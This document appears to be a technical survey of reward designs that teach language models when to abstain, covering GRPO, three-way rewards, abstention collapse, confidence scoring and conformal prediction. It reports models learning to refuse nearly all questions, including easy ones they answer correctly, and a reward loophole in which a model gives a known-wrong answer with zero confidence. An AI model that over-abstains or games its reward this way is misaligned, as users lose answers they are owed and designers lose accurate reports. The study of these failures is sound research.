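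### How an abstention competes with other responses

Most of this work uses *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and the algorithm gives each response an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the group earns the same reward, the group has no effect.

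Suppose a group of eight responses has one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, with rewards of +1, −1 and 0. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The right answer's advantage is 2.12, each abstention's is 0.71 and each wrong answer's is −0.71, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on this question. With five right answers and one wrong one, the mean would be +0.5 and each abstention's advantage would be −0.71. An abstention's advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which again gives the 50% threshold. With λ = 9, it is positive whenever more than a tenth of the attempted answers are wrong.

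The two-way reward always gives abstentions and wrong answers the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces only right answers, and abstentions disappear along with the wrong answers they might have replaced.

### Two rewards compared with three

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two schemes on factual questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the CRAG benchmark, where the model also received retrieved documents.

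| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 52.9% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74.5% |

Training with the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by about 20. This is a net benefit unless a wrong answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Wei and colleagues rank methods by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is also the average reward in three-way training. The ranking therefore favours their method, but the result also looks good under most other penalties for wrong answers.

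As the formula predicts, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 increased abstentions from 15.4% to 33.7% of questions and reduced wrong answers from 26.9% to 15.8%. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with a neutral reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while some other trained models almost always gave wrong answers.

The results were weaker for Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on multi-step questions without retrieved documents. After three-way training, it abstained on about 91% of them and answered 3.6% correctly, down from 7.9% before training. It got 5.3% wrong, so even at a 50% threshold it would have scored slightly better by abstaining on every question.

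Wei and colleagues also tried to identify in advance which questions the model couldn't answer. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and gave a reward of +1 for abstaining if none was right. This scored slightly worse than the plain three-way reward. They attribute the result to the labels going out of date as the model learned.

### Learning to abstain on everything

Three-way rewards can also produce a model that almost never answers. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap". They trained Llama-3.1-8B with rewards of +1, −1 and 0 on questions from a search engine. Accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes they tried, and with the smallest, 64, the model quickly came to abstain on every question. Every response in every group then earned 0, so learning stopped.

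Gao and colleagues trace the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common groups that mixed abstentions with other responses. An abstention always has a positive advantage in such a group, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that advantage independent of the size of the reward. If two of eight responses abstain and the rest are wrong, each abstention's advantage is 1.73, whether it earns 0.05 or 0.5 more than a wrong answer.

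This may explain a result in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model to search Wikipedia before answering. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for an abstention, so a model that maximised its expected reward would have answered whenever its chance of success was above 5%. But when the model wasn't shown examples of good searches before reinforcement learning, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right.

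### Why the usual safeguard fails

Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One might expect this penalty to pull the model back towards answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, show why it may not. Let P be the probability that the model answers, and v the log-odds of answering, which was v₀ in the original model. If each question had its own v, training would change it at a rate proportional to

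P(1 − P) × [q − λ(1 − q) − β(v − v₀)],

where q is the chance that an answer would be right and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away. The first two terms in the brackets are the expected reward for answering, and the third pulls v back towards v₀. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies all of them. It falls from 0.25 at P = 50% to about 0.001 at P = 0.1%, so the reward and the restoring force both become 250 times weaker.

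With a separate v for each question, the model would still settle close to the correct threshold. Collapse in this analysis requires three conditions:

1. Answering every question earns less on average than abstaining on every question.
2. The questions share a limited internal signal, so that losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones.
3. Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

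A strict error threshold makes the first condition easy to meet. With λ = 9, a model that is right 80% of the time earns 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 on average by always answering, so it does better by never answering. Che and colleagues prove that, under further technical conditions, the average reward then rises towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. This looks like steady improvement on a chart, so a designer has to watch the abstention rate as well.

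They tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering 500 easy questions fell from nearly 100% to below 1%, though the model still got 94–97% of them right when forced to answer. When they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. Both results held in all three training runs.

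A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered to a median of 100%, though the mean was only 65%. The theory predicts such a late recovery, but few designers would continue training long enough to see it.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report an earlier experiment that fits the first condition well, although they did not set out to test it. They trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Before training, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of questions correctly and Qwen-3-4B answered 67.5%.

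| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy at which always answering breaks even | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the break-even accuracy rose above its own accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above the break-even point in every row, and it never abstained on more than half of the questions. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, but Granite's jump is too large to be explained by the small sample.

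The first condition alone isn't enough. Before three-way training, Qwen2.5-7B got more CRAG questions wrong than right without retrieved documents, yet afterwards it still answered about a third of them. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't cover general language models, and in their experiments they limited the first word of each response to a choice between answering and refusing. They built the mix of questions to meet the first condition, so the results don't show how often collapse would occur in ordinary training.

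GRPO creates a separate problem for designers who want a strict threshold. Once the model rarely answers, a group of eight that contains any answers typically has one answer and seven abstentions. That answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever λ is, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation, by which GRPO divides. A reward designed for a 10% threshold then trains the model towards 50%. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the intended penalty. It doesn't prevent collapse, which occurred in Che and colleagues' full-model experiments with an algorithm of this kind.

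### Preventing the collapse

Gao and colleagues change the reward according to whether any response in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers get +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both get −1. If none is, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions instead reward right answers with 1 and everything else with 0, so groups with only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect. When they used this simpler reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

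Their method also moves the error threshold. If the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer, abstaining earns +1 only if all seven fail. Abstaining therefore has a higher average reward than attempting only when the chance of success is below about 20%. This puts the error threshold at about 80%, but it changes with the group size and the number of responses that abstain.

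The results are consistent with a more permissive threshold. On the search-engine questions, the new method raised Llama's share of right answers from 38.7% to 42.7% and cut wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7%. The fixed three-way reward gave 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, the new method gave 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% for the fixed reward. Gao and colleagues rank their method first for both models, using a score that penalises frequent abstention. But if each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, the fixed reward was better for Qwen.

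Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, and the designer applies the error threshold only when the model is in use. The training reward is

wy + 1 − (y − c)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Whatever the weight w, the best report is the true chance of success. But w has to be above 1. With w = 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average by answering honestly, and could earn 1 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. With w = 2, honesty earns 1.39 and the trick still earns 1.

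In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training lowered the abstention rate from 53% to about 20% and raised accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a simple probe of the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words. The approach still has a practical advantage over a three-way reward, because the designer can change the error threshold without retraining.

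### Rewards that adapt to the chance of success

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, argue that the reward for abstaining should be higher when the model is likely to fail, rather than the same for easy and hard questions. With rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, they derive a reward of 1 − 2q for abstaining, where q is the share of right answers among the attempts in the group. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the search model, give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and start from a reward of 1 − q for abstaining.

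If q is accurate, neither change moves the threshold:

- An attempt in the first scheme earns 2q − 1 on average. Abstaining is better if 1 − 2q > 2q − 1, which means q < 1/2.
- An attempt in the second scheme earns q on average. Abstaining is better if 1 − q > q, which again means q < 1/2.

Both schemes double the learning signal without changing the best decision. In the first, abstaining beats an attempt by 2 − 4q, compared with 1 − 2q when abstaining earns a fixed 0. In the second, the difference is 1 − 2q, compared with 0.5 − q when abstaining earns a fixed 0.5.

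GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so rewarding abstentions also changes the advantages of the other answers. In the earlier group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, q is 1/6, so each abstention gets a reward of 0.67. This raises the group mean and lowers the right answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54. When Pan and colleagues tested this version, accuracy fell by 0.76 points and the F1 score for abstentions rose by only 0.15. (F1 combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.) They therefore added 1 − 2q to each abstention's advantage instead of its reward. In the example, this raises each abstention's advantage from 0.71 to 1.37 and leaves the right answer's at 2.12.

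The measured benefit is small. The adjusted method had a higher F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from one training run of 20 steps. Scaling the adjustment by 0.3 made both measures much worse, while scaling it by 0.5 or using the full amount worked well, which suggests that chance has a large effect. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that they have the best F1 in five of six categories, but their discussion of the results names only one category for Llama and two for Qwen.

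Zhang and colleagues do move the threshold. They estimate q before this stage of training and give a reward of 1 − q^γ for abstaining, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than attempting an answer only if q + q^γ < 1. With γ = 0.2, which gave the best overall score, q must be below about 0.245, an error threshold of about 75%. They also lower the reward when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch, and raise it when it abstains less often. If every response abstains, the reward falls to −1, so always abstaining is no longer rewarded.

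When training started without example searches, the method with γ = 0.2 gave 45.9% right answers and a 24.6% abstention rate, whereas a fixed reward of 0.05 had led to almost constant abstention. Among models that had first learned from example searches, γ = 0.5 gave 48.4% right and 21.0% wrong answers, while a fixed reward of 0.2 gave 48.8% right and 27.3% wrong. The experiments don't separate the effect of the batch correction from that of giving larger rewards on harder questions.

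An estimate of q made in advance becomes outdated if the model improves. Suppose the model's chance of success on a question rises from 30% to 60% during training. With γ = 1 and no batch correction, abstaining still earns 0.7, so the reward still favors abstaining even though the model would now usually get the question right.

### Training on the whole trade-off

A designer may not know the right penalty during training. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do well at every abstention rate. The model always answers and then writes its confidence, and the designer later chooses a confidence level below which it abstains. The training objective is the area under the *risk–coverage curve*, which is the error rate on answered questions, averaged as the model goes from answering only its most confident case to answering all of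 them.

To improve this average, the algorithm ranks the responses in a batch by confidence. It rewards a correct answer by a weight that increases with its rank, and penalizes a wrong answer at the same rank by the same amount. With four responses, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. The penalty for a mistake is about eight times as large for the most confident answer as for the least confident, because the most confident answer counts towards the error rate at every abstention rate.

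On questions similar to those in training, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the new method reached 66.0% accuracy when it answered only the 10% of questions it was most confident about. Training for accuracy alone gave 45.5%, and training for accuracy and calibrated confidence gave 53.5%. The three models had similar accuracy when they answered every question. On questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, the new method's average confidence was 89% for right answers and 52% for wrong ones, compared with 45% and 39% for the calibrated model.

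The model that ranked better was also less well calibrated, with an average gap of 24 points between stated confidence and actual accuracy, compared with 5 points for the calibrated model. The designer therefore has to choose the cut-off by testing the model on separate questions.

Luo and colleagues used 1,272 medical exam questions to choose a confidence cut-off, aiming for 75% accuracy, and settled on 100%. On 1,273 new questions, the model answered 38 (3.0%) and left the rest to someone else. It got 30 of the 38 right (78.9%), but that is too few answers to be sure that its true accuracy was above 75%.

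### Conformal prediction and learned risk levels

*Conformal prediction* is a method for attaching a statistical guarantee to an existing model. Instead of one answer, the program gives a set of possible answers. The designer picks a risk level ε, such as 10%, and aims for sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The simplest version works as follows:

1. For each of n calibration questions with known answers, the program calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
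2. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 questions and ε = 10%, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new question, it includes every answer whose score is no higher than that cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. For a question with answer probabilities of 50%, 35%, 10% and 5%, the set would contain the first two answers. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, as long as the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions.

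The guarantee is an average over all questions, so it can hold at 90% even if the sets contain the right answer for every easy question but only half the hard ones. It also doesn't limit the error rate on the questions a program answers if it abstains whenever the set has more than one answer. Suppose 50 questions in 100 get a single answer, of which 40 are right, and the other 50 get larger sets that all contain the right answer. Coverage is 90%, but selective accuracy is 80%.

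*Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses two risk levels to set two cut-offs on a model's top probability. The program gives one answer when this probability is high, gives a set of answers when it is lower, and abstains when it is lower still. Reinforcement learning chooses the risk levels to minimise a weighted penalty for errors, large sets and abstentions. For the language model Yi-34B, the average chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one was 0.80, compared with 0.71 for a standard conformal method.

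Tayebati and colleagues report coverage of at least 90.2% on every test set in their main results. That figure isn't comparable with ordinary conformal coverage, because they also count an abstention toward coverage when it avoids a wrong guess, even though the program then gives no set that could contain the right answer.

In the published version of *CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the program chooses a separate risk level for each question. The standard guarantee doesn't cover this, because the questions that receive a particular level are no longer a random sample. The paper replaces it with a guarantee that the learned policy's measured coverage is a reliable estimate of its true coverage. This is useful for checking a finished policy, but it doesn't raise a measured coverage of 85% to 90%.

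### Risk measures in language-model training

None of these methods learns a return distribution or maximises CVaR. This matters little when answers are simply right or wrong, because a harsher penalty for wrong answers moves the abstention threshold just as CVaR does. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, a model that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 answers only when its probability of error is below 10%. Maximising expected reward with a penalty of −9 gives the same threshold.

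A learned distribution would be more useful if wrong answers differed in severity and the grader penalised them accordingly. A reward of −1 for every mistake doesn't distinguish minor errors from serious ones.

DVPO, a method from December 2025, trains a language model with a distributional critic, which estimates a range of possible values at each token. The method is meant to make training more robust to noisy rewards, and its experiments on dialogue, mathematics and science questions don't test abstention.
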